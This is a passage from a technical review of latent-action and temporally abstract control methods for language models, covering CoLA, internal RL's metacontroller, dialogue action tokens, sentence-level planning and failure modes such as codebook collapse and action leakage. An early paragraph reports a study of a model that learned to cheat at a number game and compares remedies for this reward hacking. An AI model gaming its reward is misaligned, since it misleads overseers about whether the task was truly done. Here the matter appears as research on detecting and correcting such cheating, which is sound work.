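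Simple methods can also reduce forgetting during fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that LoRA alone still causes severe forgetting. Mixing in text similar to the model's original training data and using a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without making the model worse at the new task.

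No published experiment appears to compare a latent-action policy directly with LoRA or a range of KL penalties. Researchers could train Llama with LoRA on CoLA's four reward models, compare its replies with CoLA's at equal reward, and then measure both systems on GSM8K and MathQA.

None of these methods corrects the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested four remedies on a model that had learned to cheat at a number game. All four brought cheating below 20 per cent, but only two preserved the model's ability to solve the game honestly. One penalised cheating whenever a detector caught it, and the other removed examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data. Developers could also use either remedy with a latent-action policy, because neither depends on which weights reinforcement learning updates.

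## What changes when one action governs many tokens?

CoLA's policy chooses a new action for every token, so a 300-token reply takes 300 decisions. If each action governed a sentence of 20 tokens, the same reply would take 15.

Reinforcement learning researchers call actions that span many time steps *temporally abstract*. The standard kind is an *option*, which combines a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. For a household robot, "go to the kitchen" could be an option that takes hundreds of motor commands and ends when the robot reaches the kitchen door.

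In *OLLM*, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026) added ten learned "options" to a frozen language model, but each lasts for only one token, as in CoLA. They estimate that the model could solve about 70 per cent of a set of mathematics problems if it always picked the best option, compared with 51 per cent for a model trained with LoRA. No policy has reached this upper bound, and they leave reward training to future work.

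### Fewer decisions to explore and reward

Suppose a good reply requires the right choice at every decision. An untrained policy that chose each token correctly 95 per cent of the time would produce a good 300-token reply about once in 5 million attempts. If the policy instead made 15 sentence-level decisions and got each right only half the time, it would succeed about once in 33,000 attempts, provided the language model carried out each choice correctly.

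Longer actions also make it easier to assign credit, because the policy makes fewer decisions. Each decision adds a noisy term to the policy update. If the terms vary by similar amounts, 300 decisions produce 20 times as much variance as 15 decisions.

When one action governs many tokens, the policy has fewer chances to correct a mistake and depends more on the language model to carry out each action. The system also needs a way to decide when an action ends. One solution is to give every action a fixed length, as *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) does in a planning system outside language, where each "macro-action" covers a set number of steps. But a fixed length suits writing poorly, since one point may take five words and another may take fifty.

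### Internal reinforcement learning

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues describe a method they developed at Google that learns both the actions and how long each should last. They call it *internal reinforcement learning*, or internal RL, because the policy acts on a model's internal vectors.

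They did not test it on language. Their models are autoregressive, like language models, but predict the next movement in a simulated world instead of the next word. There are two such worlds:

- **The grid world** has 49 squares, of which eight are coloured and four are walls. The agent moves one square at a time.
- **The ant world** has a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", on a smaller grid with four colours. Each action sets the torque at the robot's eight joints.

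In both worlds, the agent must visit colours in a particular order that its observations do not reveal. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and nothing otherwise. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt.

The models first learned to predict experts' movements on tasks with six colours in the grid world and three in the ant world. The test tasks were longer, with twelve and four colours respectively. In the grid world the colours always came in fixed pairs, so each pair counts as one subgoal. None of the changes from one subgoal to the next in the test tasks occurred in the training tasks.

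Sampling movements from the trained model completed a test task only about once in a million attempts, because the model reproduced the orders in its training data. Choosing at random among the four pairs in the grid world would instead get all six choices right once in 4,096 attempts, and would complete the task at that rate if the model carried out each choice correctly.

### Finding the subgoals inside the model

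The experts' recordings contained no subgoal labels, but the trained model's residual stream held information about subgoals. In the grid world, a linear classifier identified the current subgoal from the vectors in the middle of the model about 50 per cent of the time.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use this information to control the model. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that changes the vector e at one layer:

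e ← e + U e

The researchers call this matrix a *linear controller*. The change it makes depends on the current vector, whereas activation steering usually adds the same vector every time. When the researchers applied the controllers by hand in the right order, the frozen model had a high success rate on the test tasks. The controllers worked best near the middle layer.

The model could therefore already produce the required behaviour. The remaining problem was to find the controllers without labelled subgoals and to learn from rewards which order to use them in.

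### The metacontroller

A second network, the *metacontroller*, learns the controllers from unlabelled recordings while the base model stays frozen. At each step t, it works as follows:

1. An encoder takes a summary of the whole recording, including the future, and outputs the mean μₜ and variance Σₜ of a Gaussian distribution. The program draws a proposed code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers, from this distribution.
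2. A switching unit, which has no access to the future, outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1.
3. The program combines the proposal with the previous code: zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁
4. A decoder turns zₜ into the matrix Uₜ, which then changes the base model's residual stream.

The encoder has the same role as CoLA's inverse dynamics model, but it can use the rest of the recording instead of only the next token, so it can detect a goal that becomes clear only later.

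The switching rule determines how long an action lasts. Suppose the current code means "go to blue". When β is 0, the program ignores the new proposal and the model continues towards blue. When β is 1, the proposal replaces the old code completely. Values in between blend the old code with the proposal.

Training minimises this loss over the recordings:

L = Σₜ [ −log p(aₜ | o₁:ₜ, z₁:ₜ) + α · KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) ]

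Here aₜ is the expert's movement and o₁:ₜ are the observations so far. The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second penalizes the encoder when its proposals differ from a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), and α sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could use information about the future to encode a separate instruction for every movement.

The penalty also favors long actions. When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can use the standard Gaussian and incur no penalty. The total penalty is therefore lower when the encoder sends an informative code only when the subgoal changes and keeps it until the next change.

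The loss does not directly penalise switching, but β still settled close to 0 or 1, and the switches matched changes of subgoal almost perfectly.

### Training on rewards

During a real attempt, the future does not exist yet, so the encoder has nothing to summarise. Internal RL replaces it with a policy that chooses a code from past and present vectors only, just as CoLA replaces its inverse dynamics model. An attempt then proceeds as follows:

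1. The policy draws a code.
2. The decoder turns the code into a controller, and the base model makes one movement under its influence.
3. If β is below a set threshold, the same code stays in force and the model makes another movement. Otherwise the policy draws a new code.
4. At the end, the attempt earns 0 or 1, and training updates only the policy.

Everything between two switches counts as a single step for the policy. The method relies on codes drawn at random from the standard Gaussian already producing sensible behaviour, which the KL term is also meant to encourage.

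Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal RL with four alternatives, choosing the learning rate separately for each.

| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate in both worlds |
| Rewarding individual movements | Failed to learn within a million attempts |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step (β always 1) | Started relatively well but failed to improve |
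| Internal RL after training the base model and metacontroller jointly | Success stayed close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method that divides recordings into segments | Success stayed close to zero |

The version with a new code at every step is the closest to CoLA. Its early successes indicate that varying the internal vectors helps exploration even when actions are short. But its policy did not improve from those successes, which suggests that assigning credit required longer actions. CoLA can still improve on tasks where success is more frequent.

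The tasks favour internal RL because Kobayashi and colleagues built them from reusable subgoals and gave no reward for partial progress. The researchers advise caution about the size of its advantage and call for tests on larger models.

### Why the base model had to stay frozen

The failure of joint training is surprising, because adjusting both networks together gives them more freedom to reduce the loss. To investigate, Kobayashi and colleagues varied α and plotted two parts of the loss, the prediction loss (*distortion*) and the KL term (*rate*). The rate measures how much information the codes carry.

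An example with invented numbers shows how their argument works. Suppose the metacontroller can behave in three ways.

| Switching pattern | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 4 | 10 |
| At each change of subgoal | 6 | 3 |
| At every step | 30 | 2 |

Training minimises distortion + α · rate. Switching at each change of subgoal gives the lowest total for any α between about 0.04 and 3.5, so training should find this pattern without careful tuning of α. If the pattern's distortion were 9.6 instead of 3, at least one other pattern would have a lower total at every α.

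With the frozen model, distortion showed a similar sharp drop, where a small increase in rate greatly improved prediction. Just after the drop, the metacontroller switched when the subgoal changed. With joint training, the drop disappeared, and for most values of α the metacontroller switched only once, at the start.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that next-step prediction gives the model an internal representation of subgoals, which the metacontroller can use if the weights stay fixed. In the ant experiment, joint training failed even though it started from the pretrained weights. This is better evidence for freezing the weights than the grid world experiment, where joint training started from random weights.

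The plots come from one base model in each world, and the researchers judged by eye which switching patterns matched the subgoals. The finding that reward training works poorly after joint training comes from ten base models. Neither experiment tests whether freezing prevents forgetting or reward hacking.

### Less noise in the updates

Kobayashi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer actions help. They compare two ways of training the policy with the same rewards. One treats the policy as a layer of the model and calculates how each movement depended on the code. The other treats the code itself as the action.

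Suppose a single code controls the whole attempt, and the policy chooses it by adding random noise ε to its preferred value μ. If R is the final reward, the two updates are

- through the movements: R · Σₜ ∇_z log π(aₜ | sₜ, z)
- through the code: R · ε

where sₜ is the history up to step t. In both cases, the program multiplies the result by the gradient of μ to update the policy's weights.

The sum in the first update gains a random term with every movement, so its variance grows with the length of the attempt. The second update has only one random term, however long the attempt lasts. But it ignores how the code affects the movements, and its variance grows with the number of values in the code. Its advantage therefore depends on short codes that each govern many movements.

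If the policy draws a new code at every step, the second update becomes R · Σₜ εₜ (leaving out the gradients of μ), which again has a random term for every step. CoLA's actions are discrete, but it chooses one for every token, so random terms accumulate in its update too.

### How far the results might carry over to language

A text may not divide into clear subgoals the way a route between coloured squares does. A single sentence explaining why the Nile floods might introduce the cause, give an example and return to the cause.

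Training data could be another obstacle. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the metacontroller discovered better actions when the recordings it was trained on were closer to ideal performance, so they used especially clean examples. Web text is less clean, with digressions, errors and many authors who have different aims.

The learned codes were also unreliable when the researchers applied them by hand. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour, then applied them partway through attempts in new situations. This raised the ant's chance of reaching the colour from 23 to 36 per cent, and from 10 to 24 per cent when the change of subgoal was absent from the training data. A trained policy can do better than a person by learning which codes work in each situation.

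### One action for a whole reply

In the dialogue systems Zhao and colleagues built in 2019, each latent action already controlled a whole reply, so a conversation with T replies of U words each required T decisions instead of T × U.

A whole reply can vary in more ways than a single token, so the action has to carry more information. Zhao and colleagues used ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations, compared with 64 actions in CoLA.

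Longer actions did not clearly improve planning. In the haggling task, where each reply affected what the partner did next, the latent-action system earned slightly less than the word-level one. The MultiWoz task could not test this kind of planning because the program continued with the recorded conversation whatever the system wrote.

The haggling experiments exposed a problem with training on actions inferred in hindsight. In one version, the decoder trained on actions that another network had inferred with access to the correct reply. Its perplexity was 80.41 when it used actions chosen without it. Training on actions chosen from the conversation alone reduced perplexity to 5.35.

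*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies one action per reply to a much larger model, a frozen Llama-2-7B-chat. A small planner takes the model's internal vector for the conversation so far and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix expands these into two artificial token vectors. The program places the vectors before the conversation, where they influence the model's whole reply.

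Training has two stages. First, the planner and matrix learn to reproduce the model's ordinary replies, so that adding the artificial tokens does no harm. Then the planner learns from rewards while the matrix stays fixed. The researchers generated 10,000 short conversations with random changes to the actions and trained the planner on the results, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

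The system was tested on Sotopia, a collection of simulated social situations such as negotiating, persuading and cooperating. GPT-4 scored each conversation on qualities including goal completion and keeping a good relationship. The table shows the scores of three models with two partners.

| Model | Partner: Llama-2-7B | Partner: Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unsteered | 3.24 | 3.25 |
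| Llama-2-7B with the trained planner | 3.59 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 | 3.65 |

In one negotiation over shared property, the unsteered model dismissed discussion and insisted on an even split. The steered model negotiated more openly, and both sides came closer to their goals.

Li and colleagues report that the planner beat GPT-4, but its leads of 0.06 and 0.08 are smaller than the margins of error of 0.12 to 0.14 on each score. The improvement over the unsteered model is more convincing, at about 1.8 standard errors with one partner and 2.4 with the other. The conversations lasted only three rounds, so they do not test long-term planning. Li and colleagues also did not compare the planner with token-level training on the same reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using longer actions.

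### One action for each sentence

A sentence-level action could guide the structure of a long text while leaving the wording to the language model. Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024) tested this on Wikipedia articles in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*. They turned each sentence into a vector, then used a standard algorithm to group the vectors into 1,024 clusters, each of which served as a "writing action". Some of the largest clusters contained sentences about a person's education, a film's plot or a place's population.

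A separate planner learned to predict the next sentence's cluster from the preceding sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model to use the cluster as an extra input when writing the sentence. They compared three sources for this input by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Writing action given to the model | GPT-2 Small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The same one for every sentence | 26.69 | 11.81 |
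| Predicted by the planner | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| True action, taken from the real next sentence | 23.92 | 10.99 |

The predicted actions gave about 40 per cent of the improvement that the true ones did. The planner predicted the correct cluster only 24.7 per cent of the time, so better planning could help further. But the true actions contain information about the next sentence, which even a perfect planner could not always predict.

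The language model also often did not follow the plan. After training on predicted actions, GPT-2 wrote a sentence from the planned cluster about 20 per cent of the time. Training on true actions raised this to 40 per cent and made the order of topics more like that of real articles. But perplexity rose to 26.94, slightly worse than with no useful plan, because the model had learned to rely on the plan and the planner's predictions were often wrong. Jia and colleagues face a similar choice between inferred actions and the policy's own when they fine-tune CoLA.

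Planning further ahead helped only a little. *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (Mai, Cornille and Moens, 2024) extended the planner to predict up to ten sentences and gave GPT-2 ten possible plans at once instead of one. Perplexity fell from 25.54 with the original planner to 25.32, and a measure of how closely the text followed the structure of real articles showed no clear trend. Neither study trained its planner on rewards, so neither shows whether sentence-level actions make credit assignment easier.

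### Attempts with reasoning models in 2026

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have applied the complete internal RL method to a language model. Several groups have tried parts of it, mostly for mathematical reasoning.

*MetaCtrl* (2026) is similar in structure to latent-action control. A frozen language model writes a stretch of reasoning, then a separate controller picks one action from a fixed set, and the model continues. The controller is trained with rewards to balance correct answers against the computation used for reasoning. One action can therefore affect a long stretch of text, but it doesn't directly change the model's internal vectors.

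*Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses rewards to train controllers that choose how many times to adjust the model's vectors before it writes, and in which direction. These resemble the linear controllers in internal RL, except that those keep adjusting the vectors during writing until a learned switch ends the adjustment.

Other methods replace written reasoning with a series of internal vectors. Reinforcement learning needs the probability of each choice, which an ordinary model gives for tokens but not for its internal vectors. *SLPO* (2026) describes this as an open problem. Internal RL avoids it by drawing each code from a Gaussian, which has a known probability density.

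Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, also use Gaussians. They train a language model with 1 billion weights to reason in vectors, and a small network determines when it stops. Accuracy was 4.1 per cent higher than with earlier methods on four benchmarks. Unlike internal RL, their method uses rewards to update the language model itself.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) instead uses two special tokens to mark where reasoning in vectors starts and ends. The model generates these tokens like any others, so reward training can teach it when to use them. This training halved how often the model switched to reasoning in vectors.

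Learning useful actions before training on rewards also seems important. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces written reasoning with short sequences of new, abstract tokens. Three models that learned to use these tokens from rewards alone scored 82.0, 81.0 and 70.0 on MATH-500. When an earlier training stage taught them how to use the tokens first, they scored 90.8, 89.8 and 74.4.

A system can also use ordinary text to make decisions that govern many tokens. In *HiPER* (2026), a language model writes whether to change its subgoal, the subgoal itself and the next action, and training assigns credit separately to each of the three. Yang and colleagues describe ArCHer in their survey as a method that estimates the value of whole utterances but still trains the model token by token. Both methods reduce the number of steps between a decision and its reward without using a codebook or changing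 the model's internal vectors.

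## When does the latent layer make generation less controllable?

Adding a codebook and a policy to a language model creates new ways for control to fail. On MATH-500, CoLA scored 41.0 when the policy supplied the actions during fine-tuning (FTA-P) and 25.0 when the inverse dynamics model did (FTA-I), compared with 36.0 for Llama. The design helps only if training makes use of the actions, the policy can predict them, and the world model follows them, including on text unlike the training data.

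### When training uses only a few actions

If training settles on only 3 of the 64 actions, a failure called codebook collapse, the policy can choose among only three next-token distributions. Vector quantisation is prone to this because a codebook vector that starts far from every output of the inverse dynamics model is never chosen, so training never makes it useful.

CoLA's inverse dynamics model instead scores all 64 entries directly and adds noise, so it sometimes selects a low-scoring one. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods by counting the actions each used at least once. Far fewer actions remained in use under vector quantisation, while the count under direct assignment was stable. The codebook also avoided collapse when they applied the design to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

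The published comparison covers only about 600 training steps, which at the main run's batch size is roughly 0.6 billion tokens out of 200 billion. It also counts an action as alive after a single use, which is a weak test. If one action accounts for 90 per cent of the choices and the other 63 share the rest equally, all 64 are alive, but the effective number of actions is only about two. This number is e^H, where H is the entropy of the actions' shares.

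CoLA's entropy term probably contributes little. The entropy of a distribution over 64 actions is at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, so with a weight of 0.001 the term can change the loss by at most about 0.004. Because it applies to each token separately, it also rewards the inverse dynamics model for spreading probability across many actions at every token. A better term would reward concentrating probability on one action at each token while using the whole codebook over the course of the text. Jia and colleagues report no run without the entropy term.

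Collapse can return during reward training if the policy learns to favour a few actions. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* gives this as one reason for its KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.01.

Actions can also be used without having any effect. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes *posterior collapse*, in which a latent variable carries no information beyond what the model could already predict. A common remedy, called free bits, reserves a minimum amount of information for the variable, but the amount is hard to set. In *Latent Variable Model for Multi-modal Translation* (2018), translation quality stayed between 38.1 and 38.4 BLEU with up to 4 free bits but fell to 35.7 with 8, though results with 8 varied widely. The drop in CoLA's prediction loss showed that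 it did not have posterior collapse after its first training stage.

### When the action gives away the next token

An action must carry some information about the next token to control generation. Generation becomes less controllable when the action carries information that the policy cannot supply.

Suppose a worked solution contains "17 × 6 = 102". Under FTA-I, the inverse dynamics model receives "102" and picks an action that helps the world model predict it. The world model can then reduce its loss by relying on the action instead of learning to multiply. When CoLA later solves a problem by itself, the action comes from the policy, which would have to work out the product to choose the same action. Under FTA-P, the action comes from the policy during fine-tuning too, so the world model has to learn the arithmetic.

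Jia and colleagues call this a *shortcut* and use it to explain FTA-I's low score. CoLA with FTA-I solved 55 fewer problems than Llama with ordinary fine-tuning, a gap too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems. But mistakes in FTA-I's second round of behaviour cloning could also account for part of the gap, and Jia and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

Text is especially open to shortcuts. A codebook of only 64 entries has a capacity of 4.16 nats, more than twice Llama's average uncertainty about the next token. A video frame, by contrast, contains far more detail than a small code can hold. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* found no evidence of copying in its video experiments and suggests that copying is unlikely with such high-dimensional data, but this conclusion should not carry over to text.

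Even in video, some irrelevant information about the future frame leaks into the latent action. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified linear model that minimising prediction error always causes this leak when the irrelevant part of the frame varies unpredictably. They also tested LAPA, a trained robot system, on recordings in which software had replaced one robot's body with another's while keeping the movement the same.

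In the test, the inverse dynamics model received the original first frame and the altered second frame. The forward model then received the original first frame and the resulting latent action. If the action had described only the movement, the forward model would have predicted the original robot in its new position, but its prediction resembled the altered robot. The prediction's accuracy against the original robot was 7.3 decibels below that of an ordinary reconstruction, which is roughly a fivefold increase in squared error. Its accuracy against the altered robot was only 1.9 decibels lower.

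A similar test would work for text. One could take the action inferred from "The capital of France is Paris" and apply it after "The capital of Italy is". The world model should produce "Rome" if the action means something like "give the name", but it may produce "Paris" if the action encodes the token itself.

One possible remedy is to infer latent actions from observations further ahead. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, inferring them from frames up to ten steps apart doubled their quality. For text, this could mean giving the inverse dynamics model a later token instead of the next one.

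### What the training objective favours

Even without leakage, the codebook may represent the wrong things. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The next observation is

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the action and ε is every other change. The inverse and forward models are both linear. If the changes are uncorrelated with o, training them amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data varies most. The latent variable therefore captures the largest changes, whatever caused them.

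In simulations, random noise spread evenly over the observation did almost no harm, even at half the strength of the signal. Movements by other agents did more harm. When they were twice the size of the changes caused by the action, the latent variable captured the movements first, and no latent size excluded them.

The same logic should apply to text, where the distinctions that most improve prediction reduce the loss most. Suppose knowing whether the writer will choose "a" or "the" reduces the loss by 0.5 nats at one token in ten, and knowing the tone reduces it by 1 nat at one token in fifty. Averaged over all tokens, the first reduces the loss by 0.05 nats per token and the second by 0.02. A small codebook would therefore tend to encode the choice of article, although most users would rather control the tone.

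Zhang and colleagues also found that the latent variable does not capture predictable behaviour. If an expert always acts the same way in a given situation, the forward model learns that behaviour from the situation alone, and the latent variable captures only the remaining variation. Similarly, a language world model trained on uniformly polite replies would learn politeness as a fixed behaviour, and the policy would have no action to turn it off. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend varied, exploratory data. Kobayashi and colleagues got better actions from cleaner recordings, but their model was not given the order of subgoals in those recordings, so it still could not predict the important choices.

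True action labels help most. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* trained models on simulated robots with moving backgrounds, shaking cameras and changing colours. Using labels for 2.5 per cent of the data while learning the latent actions raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44 per cent of what behaviour cloning achieved with every label. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1 per cent of the data were enough to overcome the distraction of other agents' movements.

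Text has no true actions to label, but people could label properties they want to control, such as formality, in a small share of passages. Training would then include a penalty when the latent actions fail to predict those labels. *LaWAM* (2026) does something similar for robots. During training, an extra network predicts the arm's later position from the latent action, which encourages the action to represent movement instead of appearance. No published language system appears to have tried adding such a penalty. Labels would work better with actions that each cover a whole sentence than with CoLA's single-token actions, because a single token often shows no formality.

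Another remedy is to infer the latent action from one version of an event and use it to predict a different version. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps the changes common to both versions and suppresses the rest. For text, the two versions could be paraphrases. Because paraphrases rarely match token by token, this remedy would also suit longer actions better.

The advice in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* to avoid codebooks is less likely to apply to language generation. Removing quantisation greatly improved its latent actions when there were no distractors, and the paper gives one possible reason, which is that the robots' real actions were continuous. Words are discrete, and CoLA's search relies on having a short list of actions to score.

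### When the policy cannot predict the action

When the policy's actions differ from the inferred ones, the world model can receive combinations of text and action that were rare in training. Zhao and colleagues' haggling system had this problem when its decoder was trained only on inferred actions.

CoLA needs latent actions that a policy can reliably infer from what it observes, a property that Hsu and Stone (2026) call *modelability* in *ELA*. They argue that nothing makes the actions predictable when a method learns them before the policy, as CoLA does.

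The actions can collapse under the obvious fix, which is to train everything together and penalise actions that the policy predicts poorly. CoLA's figures help to explain why. Its world-model loss of 0.45 and policy loss of at least 1.32 add up to at least 1.77. A system that always picks the same action has a policy loss of zero and a world-model loss of 1.77, so its total is no higher. An objective that simply adds the two losses therefore does not reward using the actions.

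Hsu and Stone avoid this by alternately updating the networks that infer the latent actions and the policy, keeping one fixed while the other changes. Both updates also train towards features from a separate, frozen vision model, so they share a target that cannot collapse. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with five labelled demonstrations each, adding the method to an existing system called UWM raised its success rate from 19 to 59 per cent. Both versions had access to the same unlabelled recordings. The result supports the method as a whole, but because the method also adds new networks, it does not isolate the effect of making actions predictable.

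Two papers use gentler remedies. *LaWAM* adds a KL penalty while learning the latent actions so that its policy can later model them. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* jointly learns the latent variable and a predictor that estimates it from the context. Improving the predictor can then close the gap between inferred and predicted values without removing content from the variable.

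When it generates text, the multimodal system sets the temperature of its action choices to 0.1 to reduce the effect of poor predictions. At this temperature, an action that was twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely, so the policy rarely draws an unsuitable action by chance, but replies also vary less.

A high policy loss is sometimes harmless. If two actions lead to the same token, the inverse dynamics model may assign one of them arbitrarily, and the text is no worse if the policy predicts the other.

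### When the situation is new

The merge module learns each action's effect only in the contexts that appear in its training data. In other contexts, an action may have an unexpected effect or none. The table shows the smaller multimodal system's scores on each task with parts of its training removed.

| Version | Role-play, like training | Role-play, unlike training | Advice, like training | Advice, unlike training | Average |
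|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.949 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.893 |
| No text-only data | 0.932 | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.865 |
| No cycle loss | 0.921 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| No projector | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.880 |

If coverage is the explanation, removing the text-only data should lower scores most on unfamiliar tasks. It did in role-play, where the score fell by 0.054 on unfamiliar characters and 0.017 on familiar ones. On the advice task, both scores fell by 0.020. The experiment does not separate the effect of the data's variety from that of its quantity. The full training data included about 540,000 text-only passages of up to 2,048 tokens each (at most 1.1 billion tokens) and 1 billion tokens paired with images, so the version without text-only data may have trained on about half as much text.

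*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* tested latent actions learned from three kinds of simulated robot body on a fourth kind. Even the version trained with labels did no better than behaviour cloning from the few labelled examples alone. The effect on text may be milder, because language models transfer between topics more easily than a controller transfers between bodies. It would still be sensible to test a codebook learned from web text on, for example, legal contracts before relying on it there.

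### When the world model ignores the action

FTA-P avoids the shortcut but creates a different risk. The policy picks an action without access to the next token, so once the text so far is known, the action adds no information about what the training text contains next. For a given text so far, the average loss is

Σₐ π(a) · Σₓ p_data(x) · [−log p(x | a)]

where p_data(x) is the probability of token x in the fine-tuning data. For every action, the inner sum is lowest when p(x | a) equals p_data(x). The ideal world model under FTA-P therefore gives the same probabilities whichever action the policy picks, and the policy would then control nothing.

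CoLA does not go nearly this far. The merge module, through which the action enters, stays frozen during fine-tuning, and there is indirect evidence that the actions still matter afterwards. Jia and colleagues gave the fine-tuned CoLA up to eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. CoLA did better than Llama on this measure. Because its world model always takes the most probable token, repeated attempts can differ only through the actions. If fine-tuning had left the actions with no effect, all eight attempts would have been the same.

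Fine-tuning could still weaken the actions' effect without removing it, and Jia and colleagues do not report how much of the effect remains. Mixing FTA-I and FTA-P might balance the two risks. A penalty for changing how the 64 next-token distributions differ from one another might also balance them. Neither method appears in published work.

Following the latent actions reliably also helps little if the world model lacks the ability a task needs. On Countdown, CoLA and the token-level system stopped improving at the same low accuracy, so the latent layer was not the cause. The remedies are a stronger base model or further fine-tuning on the task.

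### Measurements for a new system

- **Use of the codebook:** Compute the effective number of actions on text kept out of training. Then replace the inferred actions with random ones and measure how much the world model's loss rises.
- **Leakage:** Infer actions in one context and apply them in another, as in the Paris and Rome example. Count how often the original token reappears where it does not belong.
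- **Predictability:** Average the next-token probabilities over the policy's actions and compare the resulting loss with the original model's on the same text. This ignores harmless confusion between equivalent actions.
- **Coverage:** Repeat these three measurements on kinds of text missing from the training data, and report each kind separately.
- **Obedience and ability:** Hold the text fixed, try every action and count the different top tokens, both before and after fine-tuning. Then sample many attempts at the task. If none succeeds, reward training has nothing to reinforce.

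## How does it compare with prompting, activation steering and guided decoding?

A prompt can make a reply simpler in seconds, without any training. A latent-action policy is worth building only where easier ways of steering don't work well enough, so it should be compared with those methods as well as with token-level training.

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Guided decoding | Latent-action policy |
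|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The input text | The model's internal vectors | The next-token probabilities | The action given to the world model |
| Who can use it | Anyone who can send the model text | People who run the model themselves | People with access to token probabilities | People who run a converted model |
| Timing of the choice | Before the reply | Usually before the reply, then constant | Usually at every token | At every token |
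| What needs training | Nothing | One vector per trait, from examples | A value model per reward | A codebook and world model once, then a policy per reward |
| Reach | Very wide, but the right prompt may be hard to find | Wide, until the text loses coherence | Any token with some probability | Tokens that the actions favour |
| Reliability | Varies with the model and the request | Varies with the trait and the strength | Depends on the value estimates | Good on some trained rewards, untested by hand |

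### What prompts can reach

Short prompts can usually make a plausible token the model's top choice. In a harder test on Falcon-7b, Bhargava and colleagues drew target tokens evenly from the most to the least likely, and their search found a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer for 46 per cent of them. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a short prompt could probably make any of about 30,000 tokens come next after a typical passage. After a given text, CoLA's policy can choose among at most 64.

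Among the targets the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. An output's low probability therefore does not reliably prevent a user from making a model produce it.

The 46 per cent is a minimum, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Falcon has about 10⁴⁸ possible ten-token prompts, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. Measuring the reach of a latent-action system at a single step is much easier, since it takes only 64 runs of the merge module.

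Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on prompts for *self-attention*, the operation through which token positions in a transformer exchange information. Take the output of one self-attention layer for the text alone, without a prompt. Part of that output may point in a direction that the desired output lacks, and the prompt has to cancel it. If e is this unwanted part at any one position, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output when

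‖e‖ > k · γ

where γ depends on the layer's weights, the text and the largest size allowed for the prompt's vectors. A prompt twice as long could at best cancel an unwanted part twice as large. The theorem covers one layer and can only rule outputs out, so it does not predict which prompts will work on a whole model.

Automated prompt searches also often return strings that make little sense to a reader. These prompts lose one of the main advantages of prompting, that anyone can read and edit the instruction.

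The formality experiment by Cheng and colleagues showed that ordinary, readable prompts are less dependable. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark for prompting and activation steering, treats it as an open question whether people can control model behaviour systematically and predictably.

### Prompting and latent actions on the same tasks

*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* directly compares prompting with a latent-action policy. The table gives average scores over the paper's four test sets, and a score of 1 means as good as the reference replies. The reward-training rows are also averaged over four algorithms.

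| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.692 | 0.773 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| Token-level reward training | 0.835 | 0.859 |
| Latent-action reward training | 0.891 | 0.882 |

Latent actions beat the prompt by 0.199 with the smaller model and 0.109 with the larger one. Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, which needs neither rewards nor a codebook, achieved about three-fifths of that improvement with each model.

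Prompting did much better on some tasks than on others. When the larger model played unfamiliar characters, the prompt alone scored 0.821 and latent actions averaged 0.860. On familiar advice tasks, the prompt scored 0.721 and latent actions scored 0.900. One likely reason is that the judge of the advice task receives a description of the reply the user would like. The same judge supplied the rewards, so reward training could teach a model to predict those preferences, while a model with only a prompt had no such training.

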